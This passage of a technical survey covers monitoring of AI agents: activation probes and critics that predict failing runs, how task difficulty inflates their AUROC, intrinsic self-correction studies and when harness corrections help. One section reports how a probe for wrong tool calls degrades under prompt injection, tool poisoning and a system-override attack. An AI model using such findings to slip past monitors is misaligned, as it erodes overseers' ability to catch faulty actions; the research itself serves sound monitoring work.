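With a 90% target, the cascade stops about one in ten runs that would have succeeded. In every setting, the average share of would-be successful runs that it allowed to finish was within 2.4 percentage points of the target. A single check did especially badly for Llama-3.2-3B in WebShop, where the signal appeared late, but the cascade could leave its early checks off. In ALFWorld, the household simulation, Qwen3-1.7B had few successful runs for setting the thresholds, and the cascade saved only 2% to 4%.

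A builder needs more data to certify with 95% confidence that at least 98% of good runs survive the finished cascade. This takes at least 149 new successful runs, and all 149 would have to survive. If the true survival rate were exactly 98%, the chance of all 149 surviving would be just under 5%.

In the best case, the cascade kept 90% of the successes while using 39.8% of the text, or about 2.3 times as many successes for the same amount of text. An agent could achieve that gain by moving on to new tasks of the same kind whenever it abandoned a run. If it retried the abandoned tasks instead, the gain would depend on why those runs were failing. A second attempt may succeed if the first went wrong by chance, but it would fail too if the task is beyond the agent's ability.

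### Hard tasks and failing runs

The main objection to these probes is that they may recognise hard tasks instead of failing runs, a problem Wang and colleagues pointed to in failure prediction. Ruan and colleagues tested their probes on tasks outside the training data, but they still calculated AUROC by comparing runs of different tasks.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two real bugs from Django, a web framework. An agent tried to fix each bug ten times. It succeeded nine times on the easy one and once on the hard one. Suppose a predictor ignores what happens in each run and gives every attempt a risk score equal to the bug's failure rate, 0.1 for the easy bug and 0.9 for the hard one. AUROC compares each of the 10 failures with each of the 10 successes, making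 100 pairs.

| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Points for the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bug | Easy bug | 81 | 81 |
| Easy bug | Easy bug | 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| Hard bug | Hard bug | 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| Easy bug | Hard bug | 1 | 0 |

The predictor gets 90 points out of 100, an AUROC of 0.90, without looking at a single run. In general, the pooled AUROC is a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = w × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUROC across tasks)

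The weight w is the share of pairs in which both runs are attempts at the same task by the same model. It is 18% in the Django example, but at most 0.07% in the large collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined. A pooled score therefore shows almost nothing about whether a monitor can tell apart attempts at the same task.

To measure that ability, they compared only attempts at the same task by the same model. The table shows results from about 80,000 runs by coding agents based on three Llama models. In every row except the first, the predictor is a classifier that uses the text and behaviour of the run so far.

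| Information available | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate for the task only | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 2 steps | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 steps | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 steps | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 steps | 0.746 | 0.653 |

Linear probes on activations did no better early on. The researchers trained them on runs by two other models that had attempted each of the same 500 coding tasks ten times. Within tasks, the probes averaged 0.513 for one model and 0.509 for the other over the first ten steps. For the first model, the data ruled out a true value above about 0.55. The activations almost perfectly revealed which software project the agent was working on and how long the run had become, so a probe could easily use those facts as a shortcut.

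Probes that read a model's reasoning have the same weakness. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, rebuilt a published test that predicts from the first four tokens whether a model will solve a maths problem. The pooled AUROC was 0.849, but among attempts at the same problem it was 0.496, which is about chance. A dataset with only one attempt per problem can't reveal this difference. Yeats and colleagues used such a dataset in their test of tool calls. Their result on new types of error doesn't settle whether the signal tracks errors or only hard requests, because a hard request may lead to several types of error.

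Some information about individual runs remains. Bulut found a strong early signal in three of 22 problems. In two of these, the failed attempts were much shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that the signal for coding agents grew as the run went on, even when they followed the same runs throughout. The signal was also stronger in weaker models. In a collection with 17 models, the AUROC within tasks was 0.83 for the weakest model but 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. This is a correlation, and the models also differ in other ways.

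These findings weaken the conclusions of *Doomed from the Start* but do not refute them. The paper used small models, in which a signal about individual runs is most likely. Stopping runs early also saves computation even if the probes detect only task difficulty, since a run on an impossible task is wasted too. But if the probes mainly detect difficulty, the good runs they stop will tend to be rare successes on hard tasks, which may be the most valuable. Ruan and colleagues recorded four or eight attempts at each task, so their data could be used to measure how much of the signal concerns individual runs.

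The difference affects what to do with a warning. Information about difficulty helps an agent choose which tasks to attempt, or whether to use a tool. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs with a fixed limit of 2 million tokens. Taking the tasks in turn solved 53, while a method that used success rates from another model to favour promising tasks solved 162. The gap somewhat overstates the benefit in practice, because the method was also given the average number of tokens each task used in advance.

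Adding a monitor that stopped failing runs after five steps did not help. In a test with the other model, the number of tasks solved fell by between 0.6 and 4.2, which could be due to chance. The researchers estimated from simulated monitors that stopping runs at that point would help only if the AUROC within tasks reached about 0.84 with a large budget or 0.93 with a smaller one. The early monitors they tested reached 0.50 to 0.55. The requirement may be lower if a warning leads to something less disruptive than stopping the run, such as rereading a form. A later section considers when such corrections are worthwhile.

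### Finding the step that ruined a run

Even a correct warning may not show an agent what to do next. Subhnil and colleagues divided failed attempts at maths problems into three groups. In a *capability gap*, the model had almost no chance of success from the start. In a *near miss*, it could still have reached the right answer from every point the researchers checked. In the third group, the attempt could have succeeded until one step made recovery very unlikely. An agent should seek help with a capability gap, try again after a near miss, and return to an earlier step in the third case.

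To sort the attempts, they cut each one off at various points and had the model continue from there several times. They counted a point as hopeless if at most 10% of the continuations from it reached the right answer, and the same was true of every later point. Running all these continuations takes too much computation for routine use, so they tested whether probes could provide the same information.

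The probe that predicted correctness was least useful when a single step had ruined the attempt. In the larger model, it gave 81% of these failed attempts at least a 50% chance of being correct, compared with 47% of near misses. Another probe read the same layers but was trained on the success rates of the continuations, and it showed the opposite pattern. The activations therefore contain information about the kind of failure, but a probe's output depends on how it was trained.

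A rule that guessed a late step based only on the attempt's length located the step that ruined the attempt at least as well as any single probe. In the smaller model, a probe trained specifically to find that step did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs.

### Probes under attack

A probe learns from the activations of ordinary runs, but an attack can change the model's activations. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained probes on ordinary runs of three models to detect wrong tool calls, then tested them on ordinary runs and under three kinds of attack. One of these was *prompt injection*, which hides malicious instructions in data that the agent reads. The table shows the AUROC for Qwen2.5-14B.

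| | Probe | Entropy | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.677 |
| Prompt injection | 0.702 | 0.763 | 0.718 |
| Tool poisoning | 0.731 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| System override | 0.431 | 0.758 | 0.730 |

Under the system-override attack, the probe's AUROC fell below 0.5, so it tended to rate correct calls as riskier than wrong ones. Entropy was almost unaffected. The other two models' probes also did worst under this attack, but their AUROCs stayed above 0.5. After correction for the number of comparisons, the probe was significantly worse than the simpler signals only for Qwen2.5-14B under system override.

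The comparison puts the probe at a disadvantage. It read the activations just before the model wrote the tool call, while entropy used the probabilities of the call itself. The probe also read only the last layer, and Yeats and colleagues had found that earlier layers often work better. Bhandari and Lingthep had only 1,027 ordinary steps across the three models for training. A probe with more data or a better choice of layer might perform better, but a builder can't assume that without testing it on attacked runs. A monitor can calculate entropy as a second signal with almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the probabilities.

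## Asking a model to re-examine its own reasoning

Probing requires access to a model's activations, and calculating entropy requires its token probabilities. A developer using another company's model may have neither, but can always ask the model to check its own work. In *intrinsic self-correction*, a model revises its own answer without new information from outside, such as a failed test or an error message.

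Researchers have mostly studied intrinsic self-correction with maths problems and puzzles, whose answers they can score automatically. The findings matter for agents because agents also reason between actions, and no tool result or web page will expose a mistake in that reasoning until the agent acts on it.

### Answer, critique, revise

The usual procedure is to prompt the model three times, first to give an answer, then to look for problems in that answer, and finally to revise it using that critique.

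Suppose a flight leaves Lisbon at 13:20 and lands in Copenhagen at 18:05, both local times, and the booking agent calculates its length as 4 hours 45 minutes. To correct this, the agent has to notice that the answer is wrong (detection), find that it ignored the one-hour time difference (localisation), and recalculate the length as 3 hours 45 minutes (repair). It can fail at any of these steps. It can also misjudge a correct answer as wrong and replace it with an incorrect one.

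*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) made this procedure popular. The method repeats the critique and revision up to four times, and each revision prompt includes the earlier drafts and critiques. It improved GPT-4's results on most of the seven tasks in the study. For example, when GPT-4 had to write a sentence using up to 30 given concepts, its score rose from 15% to 45%. Specific feedback worked better than generic feedback. When ChatGPT had to reverse the sentiment of a review, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback and 31.2 with generic feedback.

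The method hardly helped with maths, where none of the three models gained more than 0.2 points. ChatGPT's critique was "everything looks good" for 94% of its maths answers. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, it gained more than 5 points. The model could therefore fix some of its mistakes but seldom detected them.

### Why early gains were too high

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that in some earlier studies, the software asked the model to revise an answer only if it differed from the correct one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without this help, after up to two rounds of revision.

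| | First answer | Revised only if wrong | Revised without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

The middle column can't be lower than the first, because the software never lets the model change a correct answer. Even random guessing would produce a gain. GPT-3.5 initially got 24.2% of the common-sense questions wrong, and each question has five options. A program that replaced each wrong answer with a random pick from the untried options would fix a quarter of the errors in the first round and a third of the rest in the second. This would raise accuracy to 87.9%, almost as high as GPT-3.5's 89.7%.

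Without access to the correct answers, the models had to decide for themselves whether to change their own. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the maths problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a correct one with a wrong one than to fix a wrong one. Huang and colleagues suggest that asking a model to look for problems can itself lead it to change a good answer.

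They found two other ways a comparison can be unfair. First, the critique may contain better instructions than the first prompt. In the *Self-Refine* task with 30 concepts, the first prompt did not clearly tell the model to use all of them. After Huang and colleagues added this instruction, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts on its first attempt, and revision reduced this to 75.1%. Second, the comparison may ignore the extra model calls a method uses. In one test, copies of a model debated maths problems, producing nine responses for each, and accuracy was 83.0%. When the researchers instead took the most common of nine independent answers, accuracy was 88.2%.

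### Which tasks benefit

The models in those experiments are now old. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five newer ones on three types of task:

- *Verifiable tasks* have answers that the model can check against explicit conditions. The example is *satisfiability*, in which the model must make every part of a logical formula true.
- *Reasoning tasks* require long chains of thought. They come from BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult puzzles and questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.
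- *Word games* (Wordle, Hangman and Codenames) often have several reasonable moves, so the second look works more like a second opinion.

For all five models combined, revision improved the average score on every benchmark. The table compares satisfiability with the multiple-choice questions from BBEH. Each number is a percentage of all the problems, including those the model got right on its first attempt.

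| | Satisfiability: fixed | Satisfiability: spoiled | BBEH: fixed | BBEH: spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 | 2.1 | 8.5 | 9.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 | 0 | 12.75 | 13.25 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 7.0 | 3.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 | 0.4 | 15.5 | 9.75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 2.93 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 177 of the 234 satisfiability problems on its first attempt. On the second look, it corrected 42 of its 57 wrong answers (74%) and changed none of its correct answers to wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6%.

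On the 400 BBEH questions, the model first got 140 right and 260 wrong. When it revised its answers, it fixed 51 of the wrong ones (20%) and spoiled 53 of the right ones (38%). Revision changed the result on 104 questions, but accuracy fell only from 35% to 34.5% because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Whether revising is worthwhile depends on this balance, which the next section examines.

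A small formula shows why satisfiability benefits so much. Suppose the model has to choose true or false for A, B and C so that all three of these conditions hold:

1. A is true or B is true.
2. A is false or C is true.
3. B is false or C is false.

If the model makes all three letters true, it can check the conditions one by one and find that the third fails. This also locates the error, which must involve B or C. Making B false fixes it. With 30 letters there are more than a billion possible answers, so finding one that works can be hard, but checking an answer still takes only one pass through the conditions.

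Other questions have no such test. If a model recommends a film based on someone's favourites, it can check its choice only by making the same judgment again. If the two judgments differ, the model has little basis for choosing between them.

The results within BBEH partly support this explanation. Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how easy it is to check answers in each of 23 subtasks. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from revision, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two orders match exactly. Film recommendations had the second-lowest rating and lost 4.3 points, the largest loss. However, the largest gain, 16.2 points, was on logic grid puzzles, which the two models rated harder to check than most subtasks. The gain also correlated with the amount of reasoning a task required, with a coefficient of 0.54.

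Some of the satisfiability gain may come from better instructions. The second prompt adds no facts about the problem, but only it includes an instruction to check each condition in turn. The study also didn't compare revision with generating several independent answers using the same amount of compute. An agent that can run code is better off checking a satisfiability answer with a few lines of code, which can do so without error.

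In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a teammate to certain words and away from others. When asked to re-examine its clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 98.7% of them, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Stav and colleagues suggest treating such a high revision rate as a warning sign. But frequent revision is not always harmful. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85% of its clues, and its score rose from 1.20 to 1.29.

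### The self-correction blind spot

A model may fail to correct an error because it doesn't know better, or because it doesn't use what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by putting the same error in two places. A chat model receives a conversation as text with labels that show who wrote each part. In one version the user's message contains the wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the model's own reply begins with it and the model continues from there. Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as

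blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

For example, a model that reaches the correct answer 20% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second has a blind spot of 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without special training in reasoning. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3% on average. This raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 57% to 90%, about the same as that of the related reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, which Tsui attributes mainly to training on examples of self-correction.

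These tests used only answers that contained an error, so they can't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer. Most of the errors were also planted. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Some real errors therefore go uncorrected because they appear in the model's own output.

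In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with the kinds of label that agents use. They inserted a false claim into a model's reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and kept only the problems on which the model didn't point out the error in its next two turns. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning and name any wrong intermediate result. In the other conditions, before asking, they repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the agent's memory. The table shows the percentage of 30 maths problems on which two models explicitly rejected the claim and the percentage on which they reached the right final answer.

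| | Own reasoning only | User's message | Tool's output | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, claim rejected | 16.7 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, right final answer | 76.7 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 80.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, claim rejected | 0 | 60.0 | 3.3 | 86.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, right final answer | 70.0 | 80.0 | 86.7 | 56.7 |

The outside labels made explicit rejection much more common but did not reliably improve the final answers. None of the differences in final answers was statistically significant, and Llama's accuracy was lowest in the memory condition, where it rejected the false claim most often. Both models often ignored the claim and calculated the right value. The samples are small, with each problem accounting for 3.3 percentage points, but at least one outside label significantly increased rejection in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task.

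The reason the labels work is less clear. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised rejection by only 6.7 points, which could be due to chance, so repetition alone doesn't explain the effect. The outside role doesn't fully explain it either. When the researchers replaced the word "memory" in the label with a nonsense word and kept the label in the same system message, Qwen2.5-72B rejected only 30% of the claims, compared with 33.3% when the claims had plain brackets and no role label. The word "memory" therefore accounts for much of the difference.

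Explicit rejection could still help an agent, because a false claim left in the record may mislead a later step. However, the experimenters knew which claim was false, and an agent would first have to find it. A harness could repeat every claim to the model, labeled as coming from an outside source, but the builder would need to know how often the model rejects correct claims.

The same label can also make an agent more vulnerable to false claims. By default, Qwen2.5-72B's final answer adopted a false claim 83% of the time when the claim was in its own reasoning but only 3.3% of the time when it was in memory. After a single instruction to treat the memory as true and not verify it, the rate for claims in memory rose to 70%.

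### Whether it helps to know where the error is

If models fail mainly at finding errors, telling them where to look should help. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested this in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, using 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to tasks such as sorting words and tracking objects that people swap. Human annotators or a program marked the first mistake, if any, in each solution. GPT-4, the best model in the study, found that mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 52.9% of cases.

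To test repair separately, the researchers told PaLM 2 where the mistake was. They deleted the wrong step and everything after it, had the model generate new versions of the step until one differed from the original, and let it continue from there. Depending on the task, this fixed 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, while restarting from a random step fixed 5% to 22%. Some solutions had reached the right answer despite a mistake, and restarting from the mistake made up to 11% of the right answers wrong.

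*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) seems to contradict this. Li collected wrong answers that three models gave to school maths problems, then asked each model to correct its own, with or without a hint about which step was wrong.

| | Wrong answers | Fixed without hint | Fixed with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 5 (17%) | 8 (27%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 45 (27%) | 26 (15%) |
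| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 43 (29%) | 19 (13%) |

Li writes that the hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat fixed three more answers with a hint than without one. With only 30 wrong answers, that difference could easily be due to chance. The declines for the other two models are better evidence of the hints' effect.

Tyen and colleagues gave the model the true location of the mistake, while Li used the model's own guess and doesn't report how often those guesses were right. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its wrong answers as wrong, so its guesses about the faulty step may have been poor too. Tyen and colleagues also removed the wrong step, whereas Li asked the model to correct a solution it could still see. Sinha and colleagues found that errors in the conversation history make some models less accurate, so deleting the mistake may have been as important as locating it.

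Li's results therefore don't refute those of Tyen and colleagues. They suggest that a model shouldn't rely on its own guess about where it went wrong. To settle the matter, researchers would have to give the same models both true and guessed error locations and use the same repair method for each.

Li's study also shows that a model can correct an answer without first detecting the error. Claude 3 Haiku fixed 29% of its wrong answers when asked to check and correct them, but identified only 10% as wrong when asked just to judge them. When asked to correct an answer, the model solves the problem again and sometimes gets it right. Li tested only wrong answers, so the study can't show how many right answers the same request would have made wrong.

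A model may fail to correct an error even when it is given the error's true location. In that setting, PaLM 2 left more than half of its wrong answers uncorrected in every task. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) similarly reports that four open-weight models solved fewer than 40% of cases even when they had the error's location.

Newer models are better at finding errors. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) repeated the location test from Tyen and colleagues with models that reason at length. OpenAI's o3 located the error correctly in 64% to 92% of cases, depending on the task, compared with 17% to 62% for GPT-4. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the improvement because GPT-4 was asked about the whole solution at once. When Tyen and colleagues had GPT-4 reason about each step separately,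 it scored 91% on tracking objects, close to o3's 92%. The test also used another model's mistakes, so it doesn't show whether o3 would find its own as easily.

### Repairing errors within a single response

A model can also notice and correct a mistake while it is still writing, without a second prompt. Researchers test this by planting an error in a model's unfinished reasoning and letting the model continue. A typical error is a false sum, such as 3 + 4 = 6 in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

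*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models correct errors inserted into their reasoning. Each of seven models wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then introduced an error, for example by moving a decimal point, and the original model finished the solution. In one case, the altered text gave an overtime rate of 1.5 times normal pay instead of the 1.2 in the problem. Llama 3.3 calculated with 1.5, then noted the correct rate and redid the calculation. The table shows the percentage of school maths problems that each of four models solved.

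| | No planted error | Planted error |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 |
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 |

Llama 3.3 recovered from planted errors fairly often even though, unlike R1 and QwQ, it was not trained as a reasoning model. QwQ's ability to recover depended on the style of the text. When it continued a solution that another model had begun, its accuracy after a planted error fell to 24%, and it often didn't start its usual self-checking.

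von Recum and colleagues tested nine reasoning models with seven kinds of disruption, including false mathematical facts, wrong steps and irrelevant text. They interrupted each model's reasoning at five different points and generated eight continuations each time. In most settings, the models still reached the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations on nearly all problems. Larger models recovered more often, and early disruptions did the most damage.

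Recovery often involved short expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". When the researchers paraphrased the reasoning without changing its content, these expressions became less common and accuracy fell. Summarising an agent's reasoning to save space might have the same effect. Recovering from wrong steps and irrelevant text also took more computation, making the reasoning more than three times as long in some settings.

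Results also depend on what counts as a correction. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes fixing the planted error from silently bypassing it and still reaching the right answer. Counting only the fixes, it found self-correction in 27% of continuations. Silver and colleagues counted every right final answer, so their figures include silent bypasses.

All these figures are probably higher than they would be for mistakes the models made themselves. Silver and colleagues point out that a planted error may be easy to notice because the model would not have written it. Von Recum and colleagues also used only problems that every model had already solved, so the models had the knowledge they needed. If the booking agent doesn't know that Lisbon and Copenhagen are in different time zones, it will probably repeat the mistake when it checks its calculation.

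An outside signal can prompt a model to make a repair it would not start by itself. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, researchers inserted percentage confidence estimates into models' reasoning. In response, the models moved away from wrong lines of reasoning, although they were poor at monitoring the same reasoning themselves. The paper therefore recommends leaving error detection to an external monitor and inserting its warning into the model's reasoning, so that the model can attempt the repair.

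## Deciding whether, when and how to correct a run

A correction can do harm even when the alarm that prompted it is right. The correction may distract an agent that was about to succeed anyway, or come when nothing can save the run. A builder therefore has to weigh the runs that corrections save against the runs they spoil.

### The break-even rule

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measure both on the same tasks. The agent attempts each task once on its own and once with corrections, which gives three numbers:

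- The *failure rate*, p, is the share of tasks that the agent fails on its own.
- The *recovery rate*, r, is the share of those failures that become successes with corrections.
- The *disruption rate*, d, is the share of the agent's own successes that become failures with corrections.

Corrections save p·r of all tasks and spoil (1 − p)·d, so

change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

The change is positive when p·r + p·d is greater than d, which means

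p > d / (r + d)

If corrections recover failing runs at the same rate as they disrupt successful ones, they help only an agent that fails more than half of its tasks, because a more reliable agent has more successful runs to disrupt than failing runs to recover.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating the three rates in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before switching corrections on. They did this for the model Qwen-3-8B on 50 household tasks in ALFWorld and found p = 0.89, r = 0.12 and d = 0.56. The failure rate p is above the threshold of 0.56/0.68, or 0.82, so corrections should help. The expected gain in the success rate is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045, or about 4.5 percentage points. In the full test on 202 tasks, the success rate rose by less than that, from 5.8% to between 6.9% and 8.6%, depending on the kind of correction.

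An agent that fails 89% of the time has few successes from which to estimate the disruption rate, d. An imprecise estimate hardly matters here, because with the failure and recovery rates fixed, corrections would break even at a d of 97%. The recovery rate matters more, because corrections would do more harm than good if it were below 7% instead of 12%.

Both rates also include luck, since an agent can fail a task on one attempt and succeed on the next without any help. Suppose every task had an 11% chance of success and the corrections did nothing. The corrected runs would still seem to recover 11% of the failures and disrupt 89% of the successes. These two effects cancel out, so the net change is still a fair estimate, but a builder can't assume that r and d will stay the same on easier or harder tasks. Repeating the uncorrected runs would show how much of each rate is luck.

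### An accurate critic that did harm

Vasudev and colleagues used a small language model as a *critic*, which predicted from each action whether the run would fail. When the predicted risk exceeded 60%, the harness either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or kept the action and added a warning. The harness could intervene up to three times per run. The critic's AUROC was 0.94 on tasks outside its training data. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without the critic and, in brackets, the range across four versions of the correction.

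| | HotPotQA (questions that combine several facts) | GAIA (general assistant tasks) | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 (49.7 to 54.7) | 18.9 (8.9 to 14.5) | 5.8 (6.9 to 8.6) |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 (66.7 to 70.3) | 34.4 (23.3 to 31.1) | 14.7 (13.4 to 15.8) |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 (34.7 to 38.5) | 46.7 (12.2 to 16.7) | 16.1 (15.3 to 16.6) |

On HotPotQA, undoing actions lowered MiniMax-M2.1's score by about 26 points, while the same method and critic left GLM-4.7's score unchanged. A high failure rate is not enough for corrections to help. On GAIA, Qwen-3-8B failed 81% of tasks, and corrections still made it worse, though the GAIA results are less precise because they cover only 30 tasks.

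The high AUROC is weaker evidence than it appears. The test data came from only 21 tasks, and the score was calculated across runs of different tasks, so the critic may mainly have recognised hard tasks. The critic's choice of when to correct also added little. Qwen-3-8B answered 51% of the HotPotQA questions correctly with the critic, and 49% when the researchers made corrections just as often but at random steps.

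The benefit of correcting runs depends on how well the corrections work as well as on how accurately the monitor detects failures. The recovery rate is roughly the share of failing runs that the monitor catches, multiplied by the chance that a correction repairs a failing run. The disruption rate is the share of good runs that trigger a false alarm, multiplied by the chance that a correction spoils a good run. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of failing runs and raises false alarms in 10% of good ones. If corrections repair 10% of the failing runs they reach and spoil 60% of the good ones, the recovery rate is 8% and the disruption rate is 6%. Corrections then raise the overall success rate only if the agent would otherwise fail more than 43% of its tasks. Raising the repair rate to 40% lowers that threshold to 16%.

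With a perfect detector, d would be zero and the gain would be p·r. Vasudev and colleagues estimated this ceiling for HotPotQA by counting only the corrections to runs that had failed without them, and got 7.7 points for Qwen-3-8B, 4.7 for GLM-4.7 and 4.0 for MiniMax-M2.1.

### Early alarms, and choosing between two runs

Early alarms caused the damage on HotPotQA. In every run that the corrections spoiled, the agent had answered correctly within its first two steps without them. One question asked which star of the TV series *Roseanne* appears in the film *Scream 2*. The agent identified Laurie Metcalf immediately, but the critic raised an alarm. The agent then started a search, which triggered another alarm, and it ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax-M2.1, the share of runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

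Vasudev and colleagues suggest blocking corrections during the first two steps, which they estimate would recover 2 to 3 points. A stricter rule, which allowed corrections only after step 5, raised Qwen-3-8B's score on HotPotQA from 51% to 53%, still below the 57% it achieved without corrections. In ALFWorld, the same rule removed the benefit of corrections. The agent completed 4.3% or 5.8% of tasks, depending on the kind of correction, compared with 5.8% without any. Early corrections are harmful when the agent's first answer is usually right, but on hard tasks later ones may come too late to help.

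A builder can avoid disrupting runs by letting the agent finish the task twice and then picking the better result. Always picking correctly would gain 11.0 points for Qwen-3-8B, 6.7 for GLM-4.7 and 11.0 for MiniMax-M2.1, more than perfectly targeted corrections would for each model. But this takes two full runs, and perfect picking is as unrealistic as perfect detection. When Vasudev and colleagues used the critic's scores to choose between a successful and a failed attempt, they picked the successful one on 7 of 11 tasks for GLM-4.7 and 2 of 8 for Qwen-3-8B. Picking is much easier where software can check the result, as with a program that has good tests.

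### Waiting for the agent to repair its own error

Sometimes the best response to an error is to do nothing. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied how often *self-recovery* occurs, meaning that an agent repairs its own error without outside help. They built a dataset, ReInBench, from 1,259 recorded runs in which agents used websites and desktop programs. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label. They counted an error as repaired only when the record showed that the wrong state or the obstacle was gone.

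The agents repaired 725 of the 1,403 errors, or 52%. They repaired 55% of errors in desktop tasks, with a median of two steps from error to repair, and 33% in web tasks, with a median of three. A few took far longer, up to 78 steps. In one run, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, noticed this one step later, and reopened the airline's site. In 172 cases, the agent repaired the error without any visible sign of having recognised it.

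On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 46% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 repaired 61% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 66%. The gap between the two Claude models was about as large on tasks where all three models made errors, so easier tasks don't explain it. A harness that interrupts at every error will therefore do more unnecessary work as models improve.

Among the 727 runs that contained an error, agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs in which they repaired every error, 18.0% of runs in which they repaired some, and 20.6% of runs in which they repaired none. These figures don't show how much the repairs contributed, because an easy task makes both repair and completion more likely. Partial repair may also look useless because it is only possible in runs with at least two errors, so those runs had more problems to begin with. Some errors did not prevent completion, since agents finished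 some runs without repairing any.

The same caution applies to a second result. After an agent repaired one error, it repaired 76% of later errors of the same type but only 48% of later errors of other types. The agent may have reused what it had learned, as Duan and colleagues suggest, or the types of error it could repair once may have been easier to repair. In either case, it had not learned to avoid those errors, since it made the same type again.

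To decide whether to wait, a harness has to predict, at the time of an error, whether the agent will recover on its own. Duan and colleagues built a predictor, ReCoF, that uses the goal and up to five recent steps, including screenshots. It combines classifiers trained on past errors with a language model's estimate of how hard the current error is to repair. The table shows the results on desktop tasks as percentages. The first row is calculated from the number of errors of each kind in the test data.

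| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always predicting self-recovery | 56 | 63 | 67 |
| Accuracy of ReCoF | 74 | 77 | 77 |
| Lasting errors that ReCoF identified | 75 | 64 | 59 |
| Correct among errors that ReCoF called lasting | 70 | 72 | 71 |

The predictions are useful, but if a harness stepped in whenever ReCoF predicted a lasting error, about three in ten corrections would go to errors that the agent was about to repair. The results would probably be worse in practice, because ReCoF was given the location of each error in the experiment, and a real monitor has to find it first. Duan and colleagues made no corrections, so they could not measure whether outside help could repair the lasting errors.

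### The value of a correction

An error that will last is worth correcting only if the correction changes the outcome. *Principles of Metareasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1991) gives the theory behind this. It treats thinking as an action that takes time and can be judged by its effect on utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is. The *value of a computation* is the expected utility of what the agent does after it, minus the expected utility of what the agent would have done without it, minus the utility lost to the time it takes. The value of a check or a correction can be defined in the same way.

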